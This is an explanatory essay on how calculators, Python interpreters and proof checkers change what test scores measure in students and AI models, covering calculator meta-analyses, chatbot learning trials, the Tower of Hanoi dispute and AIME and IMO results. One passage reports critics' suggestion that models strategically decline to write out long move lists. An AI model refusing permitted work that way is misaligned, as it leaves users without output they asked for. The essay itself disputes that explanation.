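Parents' fear that children will come to depend on calculators is a claim about learning, and researchers have tested it many times. *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education* (Hembree and Dessart, 1986) is a meta-analysis that statistically combined the results of 79 research reports. Students who could use calculators during a test scored much higher than those who worked on paper, which is unsurprising because the calculator did some of the work. Tests without calculators were more informative about what students had learned. Average students who had used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally did better than other students at both basic skills and problem solving. The exception was the American fourth grade (ages nine to ten), where average students who had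 used calculators did slightly worse at computation. This suggests that calculators may do harm while children are still learning written arithmetic.

In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Calculators on Students' Achievement and Attitude Levels in Precollege Mathematics Classes*, Ellington (2003) reviewed 54 studies and found a similar split. When students had calculators in both lessons and tests, their computation, understanding of concepts and problem solving all improved. When they had calculators only in lessons, they became better at choosing a method for solving a problem, but their computation and understanding of concepts did not change. Ellington found no evidence that calculators held back mathematical skills, but called for more research on how well students retain those skills.

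Other reviews show the same pattern. *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance*, an earlier review of 34 studies, found that calculators helped with computation, especially when students also had them in the test. It found little evidence that they improved understanding. College Board cites Barton's (2000) meta-analysis of 52 studies, which found that graphing calculators and algebra software improved overall achievement and understanding, though most of the studies showed no effect on students' knowledge of procedures.

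College Board uses this research to defend allowing calculators throughout the SAT, but the evidence supports a narrower conclusion. It quotes Ellington's results for students who had calculators in both lessons and tests, which combine what the students learned with what the calculator did for them. Barton's finding about procedures suggests that calculators don't harm the skill the old no-calculator section tested, but it doesn't show that a test with a calculator can measure that skill.

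### Practising with a chatbot

With a calculator allowed, the price question still tests most of what it was meant to test, because the pupil has to set up the calculation. A chatbot can do that step too. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, tested how this affects learning in an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. They randomly assigned classes to three groups for four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session a teacher went over a topic, the students practised, and then everyone took an exam without help. One group practised with only their books and notes. Another also had a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and worked much like ChatGPT. The third had a tutoring version, which was given the correct solutions and teachers' advice about common mistakes, and was instructed to give hints rather than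 answers.

During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised students' grades by 48% and the tutoring version raised them by 127%, compared with the group that had neither. In the exam, students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the comparison group. The tutoring version largely removed this harm, but its advantage in practice did not carry over to the exam.

Many students had asked the ordinary chatbot for the answer, which suggests that they used it to avoid work they would have learned from. The chatbot was also wrong about half the time, so its mistakes may have contributed. Newer models make far fewer mistakes on school mathematics, but more accurate answers would not help students learn if they only copy them.

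Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar effect among adults in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a Python library they didn't know, and gave half of them an AI assistant. On a quiz taken afterwards without the assistant, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. Within the AI group, those who had asked for explanations tended to do better than those who had let the assistant write the code. This comparison is weaker than the main one because participants chose how to use the assistant.

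A trial in Nigeria had more encouraging results. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) reports that students who used a chatbot under a teacher's guidance in six weeks of after-school lessons scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than other students on a pen-and-paper test. But the other students had no extra lessons, so the trial can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the additional teaching.

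In the Turkish trial, the tool-assisted score rose while the unaided score fell, so a large gain with a tool is no evidence that the user can do more without it. This harm doesn't carry over directly to AI models, because calling Python during a test doesn't change a model's network the way practice changes a student's brain. A model could come to rely on tools only if its developer trained it that way.

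### Mistaking the tool's knowledge for one's own

The Turkish students who had used the ordinary chatbot did not realise that they had done worse in the exam. Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) found a related illusion in *Searching for Explanations*, a set of nine online experiments with 152 to 302 participants each. In the basic design, one group searched the web for answers to questions such as how a zip works, and the other group answered without outside help. Both groups then rated how well they could explain things in unrelated subjects, and the searchers rated themselves higher.

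In further experiments, the gap remained when both groups read the same material for the same length of time, and even when the search engine found nothing useful. The searchers seem to have believed that the knowledge was in their heads. When the researchers asked people to choose a picture of how active their brains would be while answering, the searchers chose more active brains. This counts against a reply that a supporter of the extended mind thesis might make, that the searchers were reasonably counting the internet as part of their own minds.

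Later work supports the finding. Eliseev and Marsh (2023) replicated it in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, which reports four experiments. *People mistake the internet's knowledge for their own* (Ward, 2021) reports eight experiments with 1,917 people. Ward found that those who had used Google to answer general knowledge questions expected to do better on a later test without it. Slowing the search results removed the effect, perhaps because the wait reminded people that they were looking things up.

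If people misjudge their own share of the work so easily, their impressions of who did what in a conversation with an AI system are also weak evidence. The only reliable way to find out what someone can do without a tool is to test them without it.

### "Humans use calculators, so AI may too"

Defenders of tool-assisted AI scores often compare models that use tools with people who use them. We say that an engineer worked out the load on a beam, even if a calculator did the arithmetic. They argue that a model that calls Python does the same thing, so it deserves the same credit.

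The comparison works well where the tool is standard equipment and whoever uses it sets up the problem. Engineers normally have calculators, and many AI products now come with a code interpreter. A model that answers the price question by writing `print(1.2 * 0.8)` has made the decision that the question was testing. Like the written setup in AP Calculus, the program shows a marker what the model contributed. If a person had asked the model to multiply 1.2 by 0.8, that person would get the credit for setting up the problem.

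Exams often forbid calculators, even for people who will use them for the rest of their lives. Accountants use spreadsheets, but that isn't evidence of whether an accountant, or a model, can do long division. Human practice can't settle whether a tool-assisted score should count until someone says which skill the score is supposed to measure.

A Python interpreter is also much more powerful than the calculators in these exams. With the free library SymPy, it can expand brackets, solve equations and integrate symbolically. It can read stored files, and it can connect to the internet unless the harness prevents it. Any of these features would get a calculator banned from a GCSE exam. The human equivalent of a model with Python is a candidate with a programmable computer, which would normally be against the rules of both the GCSE and the SAT.

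Calculator bans in schools don't automatically justify banning tools in AI tests. Schools restrict calculators partly because children need arithmetic to learn algebra later, and partly because some families can afford better calculators than others. Neither reason matters much for a finished model that always comes with a Python interpreter. The concern about test validity does apply, because an arithmetic test stops measuring the model's own arithmetic when Python does the sums.

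The comparison is weakest when someone sets an AI system's score beside a human average. If the people worked without the system's tools, the gap between the scores reflects both the effect of the tools and any difference in ability. For instance, the human testers of ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games for AI systems, had no code tools. The same problem arises in school exams, and College Board's AP Calculus committee holds that no exam can be fair to all students if their calculators differ too much in power.

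Giving the human group Python would solve only part of the problem, since many people can't program. College Board advises students to bring a calculator they already know how to use, and Claude also practised with its tools in training. For a fair comparison, the human group would need time to practise with Python before the test.

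## The Tower of Hanoi dispute: solving a puzzle by writing a program

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that AI models which could solve small versions of the Tower of Hanoi failed badly on larger ones. A month later, another group gave similar models a Python interpreter, and the failures on that puzzle disappeared. The two groups measured different skills because only the second let models use tools, and people still disagree about which skill should count as reasoning.

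### A short program with a long answer

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

The largest disc can't move to the third peg until all the others are on the middle one. To move *n* discs, the player moves the *n* − 1 smaller discs to the middle peg, moves the largest disc across, and moves the smaller ones on top of it. If M(*n*) is the minimum number of moves, then M(*n*) = 2M(*n* − 1) + 1. Since one disc takes one move, two, three and four discs take 3, 7 and 15, and *n* discs take 2^*n* − 1. Eight discs take 255 moves, ten take 1,023, and twenty take more than a million.

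The same three steps make a program:

```python
def hanoi(n, start, goal, spare):
    if n > 0:
        hanoi(n - 1, start, spare, goal)
        print("disc", n, "from", start, "to", goal)
        hanoi(n - 1, spare, goal, start)
```

The function calls itself to move the smaller stack, a technique called recursion. These five lines work for any number of discs, but the list of moves they print roughly doubles in length with each extra disc. Someone can know exactly how to find the moves and still make a mistake while writing them out.

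### Collapse at eight discs

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, the Apple paper, tested *reasoning models*, which generate a long stretch of working before they answer. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model derived from R1, and two settings of OpenAI's o3-mini. None of the models had tools. There were four puzzles:

- **Tower of Hanoi**, with more and more discs.
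- **Checker Jumping**, in which *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour. The minimum is (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- **River Crossing**, in which *n* actors and their *n* agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World**, in which the player rearranges stacked blocks into a given order by moving only the top ones.

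Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A simulator checked each move in order and accepted any legal solution, even one longer than necessary, but a single illegal move made the attempt a failure.

The reasoning models' accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi began to collapse at seven or eight discs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five discs, which take 31 moves. With eight, which take 255, its first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50. Claude found River Crossing much harder. The puzzle takes only 11 crossings with three pairs, and Claude's first error came as early as the fourth. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles in training. They also found that the models wrote less reasoning near the point of collapse, although they had plenty of room for more.

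The most surprising result came when Shojaee and colleagues put the algorithm in the prompt. The models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes, even though following an algorithm should be easier than devising one. The researchers concluded that the models have trouble carrying out logical steps, as well as finding them.

Giving the models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi probably told them nothing new, because the recursive solution is in many programming textbooks. If they already knew the method and made mistakes in following it, a reminder would not help. Shojaee and colleagues respond that a supplied algorithm did not help in Checker Jumping either, where the models were less likely to know it already. But the pseudocode for that puzzle describes a trial-and-error search that backs out of dead ends. A model that followed it would still have to explore many moves,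 so the puzzle did not test only the ability to follow fixed steps.

### How far small slips explain the collapse

Some critics objected in *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the answers were too long. They called for tests that can distinguish "reasoning from typing", and for checks that every puzzle has a solution. The comment's human co-author credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Sceptics emphasised this, but the validity of the objections doesn't depend on who wrote them.

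The objection about length holds for the largest puzzles. If each move takes about ten tokens, the 4,095 moves for 12 discs take about 41,000. The prompt asked for the full list in both the working and the answer, and writing it twice would exceed the 64,000-token limit. Shojaee and colleagues dropped everything above 12 discs from their revised paper. But the 255 moves for eight discs take only about 2,500 tokens. Gary Marcus makes this point in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, and it seems decisive, because a limit on length can't explain the failures at that size.

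Small slips might explain the failures, because they add up over a list of moves as they do in a long multiplication. The table assumes that a model knows the procedure and again has an independent 99.9% chance of getting each step right.

| Discs | Moves | Chance that every move is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

Adding four discs lowers the score from 77% to 2%, even though the model's understanding of the method doesn't change. A steep drop is therefore poor evidence that a model has stopped understanding the puzzle.

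However, a constant error rate per move doesn't fit Apple's results. If "almost perfect" at 31 moves means 99%, the same rate would give 92% at 255 moves, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored close to zero. Its errors must have become more frequent in longer tasks.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a reason. A language model uses a mechanism called attention to pick out the relevant parts of the text so far. They propose that small errors in attention build up over a long text until they cross a threshold and the model outputs a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy on a task of length *c* is

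γ(*q*/2, *q*/(2*rc*²)) / Γ(*q*/2),

where *r* measures the noise, *q* is roughly the number of plausible ways to go wrong, and γ and Γ are the incomplete and ordinary gamma functions. When *q* is 2, this simplifies to 1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²)). Choosing *r* so that accuracy is 99% at 31 moves then gives about 7% at 255. The value of *q* here is only an illustration, but it shows that accumulating noise can turn near-perfect performance into near-total failure within three extra discs.

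To test the idea, Raju and Netrapalli asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 for the first *c* moves of a ten-disc puzzle. They labelled the discs in a random order, so that a memorised answer would be wrong, and supplied a simple rule for choosing which disc to move, based on the last 1 in the move number when written in binary. Move 12 is 1100, whose last 1 is in the third place from the right, so the third-smallest disc moves. Accuracy still fell as *c* grew, and the formula fitted the decline well. Raju and Netrapalli conclude that accumulated random errors caused the decline, not a failure of reasoning.

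The formula also fit most of their other tasks well, though it failed completely for ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro. They suspect the model was using different methods at different lengths, because the formula worked once they made the model use a single method. A good fit doesn't prove the proposed cause is right. Anyone who thinks careful execution is part of reasoning can also accept the whole account and still agree with Apple.

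Neither explanation easily accounts for one of Apple's observations. The first 1,023 moves of the shortest 12-disc solution are the same as the full 10-disc solution. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with 10 discs but went wrong before move 50 with 12. Something about the larger puzzle seems to have caused the error before the model reached the extra moves.

Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, on nine puzzles. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but dropped abruptly on larger ones, often by more than 50%. The researchers expected accuracy to decline gradually if a model was reasoning algorithmically, so they took abrupt drops as a sign of pattern matching. That inference is unsafe for the Tower of Hanoi,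 at least, because each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, and each move is a chance to make a mistake.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) instead measured accuracy against the number of exact steps. Accuracy was 78% at 10 steps, 34% at 30 and below 10% at 50. If the error rate per step had stayed constant, accuracy would have been 47% at 30 steps and 29% at 50, so here too the errors grew more frequent. Guo and colleagues recommend using a tool for such work beyond about 20 steps. The leading models of late 2026 are newer than any in these studies, so these thresholds shouldn't be taken as the newer models' limits.

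### The same puzzles with a Python interpreter

*Thinking Isn't an Illusion* (Song, Yue and Zhang, 2025) repeated Apple's puzzles with tools. The study covered two ordinary models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 3, and their reasoning versions, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 Thinking. In the main tool condition, the model wrote a Python program and an interpreter ran it to produce the moves. Each model had five attempts at each of six puzzle sizes, from 3 to 13.

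| Puzzle | No tools | Model writes a program, Python runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | DeepSeek models mostly succeed up to 7 discs; no model succeeds from 9 | All four models succeed every time |
| Checker Jumping | No successes | No successes |
| River Crossing | One success, by R1 with 3 pairs | R1 succeeds 4 times in 5 at every size; the others never do |
| Blocks World | Some successes up to 7 blocks, none from 9 | R1 and Qwen 3 Thinking always succeed; Qwen 3 succeeds 2 times in 5 and V3 once in 5 |

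Five attempts is a small sample, since a method that worked 45% of the time would still fail all five about once in twenty. But the contrast on the Tower of Hanoi is too large and consistent to be luck.

Two further conditions help show what the Python interpreter contributed. In one, the model wrote a program and then worked through it itself, without Python. In the other, it had a scratchpad, an external memory where it could save notes and build up its answer in up to five stages. In both conditions, every model failed every time on puzzles with nine or more discs. Writing a program or keeping notes was not enough, and the models needed something to execute the program without errors. The scratchpad did help in Blocks World, where R1 solved most puzzles of 7 to 11 blocks with it and none without tools.

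With Python, each model's score on a puzzle was the same at every size. R1 solved River Crossing four times in five whether there were three pairs or thirteen. This makes sense if each program worked either for all sizes or for none. Scores no longer depended on the number of moves, but on whether the model could write a correct program.

Some of the River Crossing scores may be wrong, though. Song and colleagues say they kept Apple's boat sizes, which allow three people in the boat for the larger puzzles. Apple later dropped puzzles with six or more pairs because they need a boat that holds four. If the boats did hold three, those puzzles had no solution, and the reported successes for seven or more pairs can't be right. The result for five pairs isn't affected.

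Checker Jumping is the opposite case. With three checkers on each side, the board has only 140 arrangements, and a program that tried every legal move would find the answer almost instantly. The interpreter could have run such a program, so the models apparently failed to write one. However, every model scored zero with every method at every size, which might also mean the test was faulty, for example because of a mismatch in how it recorded moves.

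These results are evidence against one of Apple's arguments. Shojaee and colleagues ask how a model that can't reliably carry out a sequence of steps could write complex code. The Hanoi program isn't complex, but the models wrote it perfectly while failing to carry out its steps. People are often like this too. A programmer can write a correct sorting routine in a few minutes but would probably make mistakes sorting ten thousand numbers by hand.

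### Credit for the program

Shojaee and colleagues deliberately barred tools. They argue that programs for these puzzles are well known and probably in the training data, so a correct program would reveal nothing about how well a model understands the problem. They cite the Chinese room as a case of using tools without understanding, and compare the models to a student who objects to integrating by hand when software can do it. Marcus uses the same comparison.

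The Hanoi program is weak evidence because it is a beginner's exercise and can't be used to distinguish the models. All four wrote it correctly every time, including Qwen 3 Thinking, which solved only one in five of the five-disc puzzles without tools.

But the programs do provide some evidence about the models' own abilities. On the smaller River Crossing puzzles, R1 succeeded four times in five and V3 never did, although both had the same interpreter, so the difference must have come from the models. R1 is the reasoning version of V3, so both had probably seen similar code in training, and R1's extra training seems to have helped it do more than recall that code.

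Many of Apple's critics think that choosing and writing the right algorithm is the competence that matters. In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) accept Apple's data but attribute the collapse largely to the test conditions, including the ban on tools. The Decoder reports that models in the group's own experiments solved harder puzzles once they had tools. AP Calculus marking offers some support for the critics' view, since students get marks for setting up an integral and can use a calculator to evaluate it, though markers would still want to know that a student hadn't memorised the setup.

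Critics also complain that listing hundreds of moves tests patience. Dubach's *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike* summarises them as saying that models strategically decline to write out so many steps. The shorter working near the collapse fits this idea, and on Harding and Sharadin's definition a refusal wouldn't count against a capability. But refusal can't be the whole explanation, because Apple analysed only answers in the requested format, and a model that makes an illegal move 45 steps into a list has not declined to write it.

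Marcus accepts that models can solve some of the puzzles with code, and calls this a "huge win for neurosymbolic AI", which combines neural networks with symbolic programs. The models could not reliably solve the puzzles without code, which is symbolic. Marcus adds that fetching the right code without understanding it is less useful when a problem is new or circumstances keep changing.

In April 2026, Marcus returned to the argument in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, which reports on a study from Tufts University. Robots in the study attempted a version of the Tower of Hanoi with blocks. With three blocks, a hybrid of a neural network and a symbolic planner succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 34% for the best vision-language-action model, a relative of language models that controls a robot directly. With four blocks, which the hybrid had not seen before, it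 succeeded 78% of the time and the other models always failed. The hybrid also used nearly a hundred times less energy.

The study is good evidence that a planner helps with planning. It is weaker evidence about who deserves the credit when a language model writes its own program, because the hybrid, as Marcus notes, was built for the purpose. Its builders had already decided that the task needed a planner. In the tests by Song and colleagues, the researchers told the model to write a program, but the model had to work out what the program should do. One can agree with Marcus that the best systems combine networks with symbolic code and still credit the network with producing the code, as the critics do.

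In Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, Marcus credits Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who works on planning, with perhaps the first evidence that a reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, had the kind of problem Apple found. Kambhampati and colleagues have also argued that language models can help with planning if they propose plans and a separate program, called a *verifier*, checks them and sends back any faulty plan for another try. In their view, the model supplies ideas, but the verifier provides the assurance that the final plan works.

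The verifier does seem to provide the assurance that an accepted plan is correct. If a model's drafts are correct only 5% of the time, a verifier that checks up to 50 independent drafts will accept a correct plan about 92% of the time and never accept a wrong one. But the verifier can't find the plan by itself. A program that picked legal moves at random would have about a 1 in 10^121 chance of producing the shortest solution for eight discs, and no feasible number of checks would make up for that. A fair account of such a system would give the model's success rate on a single draft as well as the final score.

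The argument applies less directly to the Hanoi program. The Python interpreter ran whatever the model wrote without checking it against the rules of the puzzle, so a wrong program would have produced a wrong list of moves. Proof checkers in mathematics are much closer to what Kambhampati has in mind.

### Using a map and making one

Part of the disagreement is about how much to infer from a success. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, describes two systems that hold the same map of six places. They search for routes in the same way and answer every possible question about the map identically. Each then receives reports about which of the 15 possible connections exist in a different area. One system draws a new map from the reports, while the other can only keep using the old one. No question about the first map, however difficult, would have revealed this difference.

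Once a model has a working program, solving the Tower of Hanoi with 13 discs is hardly more informative than solving it with eight, because the same five lines of code solve both. To learn more, an experimenter has to change the kind of task, not just its size.

Wu separates five capacities: tracking a situation, applying a structure one already has, acquiring a new one from an explicit description, acquiring one from observations, and keeping it for later use. Evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the next. Applied to the Tower of Hanoi, the distinctions suggest five different tests:

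- **Tracking:** say where every disc is after a given list of moves. Apple's test depends heavily on this.
- **Applying:** use the standard program to list the moves for 13 discs.
- **Acquiring from a description:** write a program for a version in which discs may move only between neighbouring pegs. The standard program breaks this rule, and the shortest solution now takes 3^*n* − 1 moves.
- **Acquiring from observations:** work out an unstated rule from examples of legal and illegal moves, and then solve the puzzle.
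- **Keeping:** solve the new version again in a later session, without another explanation.

River Crossing comes close to the third test because the prompt states the rules in words, but it is an old puzzle with published solutions. The neighbouring-pegs version of the Tower of Hanoi is in some textbooks too, so an experimenter would do better to invent a new rule.

Under Wu's argument, a person or system that uses someone else's map can also deserve credit. A traveller who finds a route that the mapmaker never noticed has achieved something. Similarly, a model that learned the Hanoi program from its training data can deserve credit for recognising where the program applies and adapting it. But it hasn't shown that it could have devised the program from the rules alone.

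Wu also asks that any claim about a capacity specify who or what has it, and with which resources. This matters most for the fifth test, where the ability to keep a new solution belongs to the network and its harness together, as with the file of notes that resembled Otto's notebook.

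## Competition mathematics with code and proof checkers

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong school students in the United States. It has 15 questions, each with a whole-number answer from 0 to 999. Contestants have three hours and may not use calculators. AI developers like the AIME because a computer can mark it instantly. But a model gets full marks for a correct answer however it finds it, and a model with Python can use methods that are unavailable to contestants.

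### AIME scores with and without Python

OpenAI (2025) reported that o4-mini answered 99.5% of the 2025 AIME questions correctly with Python, and o3 answered 98.4%, when it released the two reasoning models in April 2025. Those scores are for a single attempt. Both models scored 100% when each made eight attempts and gave its most common answer. Without tools, o4-mini scored 92.7%, according to AI News, so Python cut its error rate from about one question in 14 to one in 200. OpenAI describes o3's improvement as similar.

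OpenAI also warned readers not to compare these scores with those of models that had no tools, because a computer makes the AIME much easier. If one developer tests with Python and another without, the gap between their models may be due entirely to the interpreter. It is more useful to compare o4-mini's scores with and without Python, because the 6.8-point gain is what Python added to the model. This is the first of the two differences in the multiplication example, but it doesn't show how Python helped.

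Scores with Python soon became too high to tell models apart. In a later chart from OpenAI, the smaller of its two gpt-oss models scored 98.7% on the 2025 AIME with tools, compared with 97.9% for the larger one. On a test of advanced science questions without tools, the larger model scored 80.1% and the smaller one 71.5%.

By 2026 the best models no longer needed Python for contests at the level of the AIME. In July, several earned full marks on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems, which are much harder. At least one had no tool except a way to submit its answer.

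### One counting problem, two solutions

This invented problem is typical of the AIME. How many subsets of the numbers 1 to 13, including the empty set, contain no two numbers that differ by exactly 3?

A contestant might notice that the rule only connects numbers that are three apart. The 13 numbers therefore form three separate chains:

- 1, 4, 7, 10, 13
- 2, 5, 8, 11
- 3, 6, 9, 12

Within a chain, the rule forbids choosing two neighbours. Let *a*(*n*) be the number of ways to choose from a chain of *n* numbers. Leaving out the last number gives *a*(*n* − 1) ways to choose from the rest. Choosing it rules out its neighbour, which leaves *a*(*n* − 2) ways. So *a*(*n*) = *a*(*n* − 1) + *a*(*n* − 2). Since *a*(0) = 1 and *a*(1) = 2, the next values are 3, 5, 8 and 13. The chains don't affect one another, so the answer is 13 × 8 × 8 = 832.

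A model with Python can skip all of this and try every subset:

```python
from itertools import combinations

count = 0
for size in range(14):
    for subset in combinations(range(1, 14), size):
        if all(b - a != 3 for a, b in combinations(subset, 2)):
            count += 1
print(count)
```

The program checks 8,192 subsets in a fraction of a second and prints 832. Whoever writes it has to understand the question, but doesn't need to find the chains or the formula, or know why the three numbers should be multiplied. The interpreter removes the need for the mathematical idea, which pupils still needed when a calculator did the multiplication in the price question.

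A small change to the question makes the mathematical idea necessary again. Suppose the numbers run from 1 to 300, and the question asks for the last three digits of the total. There are now about 2 × 10^90 subsets, far too many for any computer to try. A model that has found the chains can still use Python to calculate *a*(100), cube it and get 776, but the interpreter now does only the arithmetic. A tool-assisted score on a contest with both kinds of question therefore combines two different skills.

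A model could also use Python without finding the chains or trying every subset. It could run the first program for the numbers 1 to 3, 1 to 6, 1 to 9 and 1 to 12, and get 8, 27, 125 and 512. These are the cubes of 2, 3, 5 and 8, which are consecutive Fibonacci numbers. The model could guess that the pattern continues to 300 and get full marks for the answer on the AIME without knowing why the pattern holds. The IMO would not accept this, because its markers grade proofs.

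### Lean and the 2024 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives contestants six problems, worth seven points each, over two sessions of four and a half hours. A program that tries cases can suggest an answer, but it usually can't prove a statement about infinitely many numbers. If someone writes a statement and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, a *proof checker* can confirm that every step follows from the rules of logic and results already proved.

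Google DeepMind's AlphaProof attempted the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems after people translated them into Lean. Its network proposed proof steps, and Lean rejected the invalid ones and returned what remained to be proved after the valid ones. The system searched through many such sequences until nothing remained. A second system, AlphaGeometry 2, handled geometry. Together they solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, a post from a company that makes a coding agent, adds that one problem took minutes and others took up to three days, which is longer than students are allowed.

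The translation was also part of the work, because a checker only confirms a proof of the statement it receives. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, subtraction stops at zero, so 0 − 1 is 0. The statement that *n* − 1 is less than *n* is therefore false when *n* is 0, although it is always true in ordinary arithmetic. A translator who overlooks this changes the problem, and Lean reports no error. In 2024, people did the translation, so the result was not evidence that the system could read an Olympiad problem and translate it correctly.

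### Why failed attempts become harmless

Lean serves the same purpose as the verifier in Kambhampati's planning systems. It identifies a valid proof however many invalid ones come before it, and the failed attempts waste only computing time.

On the AIME, the model gets no feedback on which answer is right, so OpenAI's method of taking the most common of eight answers works only if the right answer comes up most often. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, more attempts make the vote more likely to be wrong.

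The checker can therefore turn a rare success into a reliable one, and Harding and Sharadin's definition of capability requires reliable success. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts lacks the capability when it has to submit its first attempt. If Lean and the search count as background conditions, like the Python interpreter, the same model may have it. But the final score doesn't show how often a single attempt succeeds, as with the planning systems.

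In the 2024 result, AlphaProof relied on Lean to recognise which of its attempts were proofs. Contestants have to do this themselves, and it is a large part of what mathematicians learn to do. The number of failed attempts is a weaker objection to the result, because contestants also fill pages with them and lose no marks.

### Proofs in ordinary language

In 2025, some developers had the model do this job itself. Willison, in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI's description of the test conditions. An experimental model read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, in two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or internet access. Three former IMO medallists gave the proofs 35 of 42 points, the minimum for a gold medal, as Scientific American reported. A version of Google's Gemini Deep Think, also working from the official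 wording, scored 35 too, and IMO coordinators certified its result.

OpenAI's Noam Brown, whom Willison also quotes, said that the IMO had invited the company to take part in a formal version of the contest, in Lean, and that the company declined because it was working on general reasoning in ordinary language. The start-up Harmonic did use Lean, in the system that *How Aristotle Achieved its IMO Gold Medal-Level Performance* describes. The gold-level scores covered different work, because Harmonic's system could use Lean to check whether a proof was finished, while OpenAI's model had to judge that on its own.

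A harness that makes a language model check its own proofs falls between these two approaches. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, by Huang and Yang, describes prompts that made a model look for errors in a proof and repair them. With this harness, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems. Without it, they scored between 21% and 38%, even when the researchers took the best of 32 solutions. All the mathematics came from the model, so this improvement is easier to credit to it than one that depends on Lean. But someone who types the problem into a chatbot and reads its first reply will not get the higher score.

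A model that checks proofs will sometimes accept an invalid one, and this matters most when valid proofs are rare. Suppose 1% of attempts are valid, and the model accepts all of these but also 2% of the invalid ones. Only about a third of the proofs it accepts will be valid. If a stricter model accepts half of the valid proofs and 0.1% of the invalid ones, about 83% of the proofs it accepts will be valid. The stricter model needs twice as many attempts to find a valid proof, but each attempt takes little compute.

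The Chinese company MiniMax built MaxProof, a system in which one model writes, criticises and repairs proofs. *Generate, Critique, Repair*, from Engineer's Codex, attributes much of the system's success to a checker that discards some good proofs to avoid accepting bad ones. MaxProof scored 35 on the 2025 IMO problems and 36 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad problems. The same model scored 27 and 26 with a single attempt.

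### The perfect scores of July 2026

In July 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their AI systems had scored 42 out of 42 at that year's IMO. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did as well. According to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, companies received the problems after the students had sat the exam and had to submit solutions within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the rules prohibited human intervention during the test and that the IMO's organisers graded the solutions.

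Those conditions rule out human help but not tools, and Xiaohongshu's entry used tools. Van Weelie (2026), in *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview*, reports that the company's AI lab said in August it had built a special harness around one branch of its model to generate proofs recursively and to evaluate and improve them with tools. Van Weelie objects to crediting the score to the model the lab then released, because the public received neither that branch nor the harness. Earlier news reports gave a simpler account. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, wrote that the model itself had solved all six problems.

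Other tests suggest that a perfect score no longer requires such a harness. Cline gave eight models the 2026 problems with no internet access and no tools except one for submitting a solution. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42, Claude Fable 5 scored 41, and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30, one point above the gold-medal cutoff, at a cost of about 12 cents. Two other AI models graded the anonymized proofs, and a third settled disagreements. The investor Deedy Das reported that all four leading systems he tried scored 42.

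Cline ran several attempts and kept each model's best score on each problem. Human contestants can't submit several solutions and have only the best one counted. A model with a 50% chance of solving each problem would have only a 1.6% chance of solving all six in one run, but a 68% chance if it made four attempts at each problem and the best was kept. The graders in effect picked out the successful attempts, as Lean did for AlphaProof, but they did so after the models had finished.

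### When a tool makes the score worse

Cline also had to repair its harness because some models lost points through faulty calls to the submission tool. Tool calls can cause greater losses than this. *Are Tools All We Need?* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) calls the loss a "tool-use tax" and measures where it comes from.

They used school word problems from a collection called GSM8K, both in their original form and with distracting material added, such as irrelevant background or a similar set of people and objects. The only tool was a calculator. Each model worked under four conditions, each of which added one part of the tool loop:

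| Condition | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary written working, no tool | 85.4% | 91.4% | 90.7% |
| Prompt in the format for tool calls, still no tool | 84.8% | 78.6% | 86.8% |
| Tool calls to a dummy calculator that does no calculation | 30.6% | 50.9% | 48.8% |
| Tool calls to a working calculator | 52.1% | 75.8% | 76.6% |

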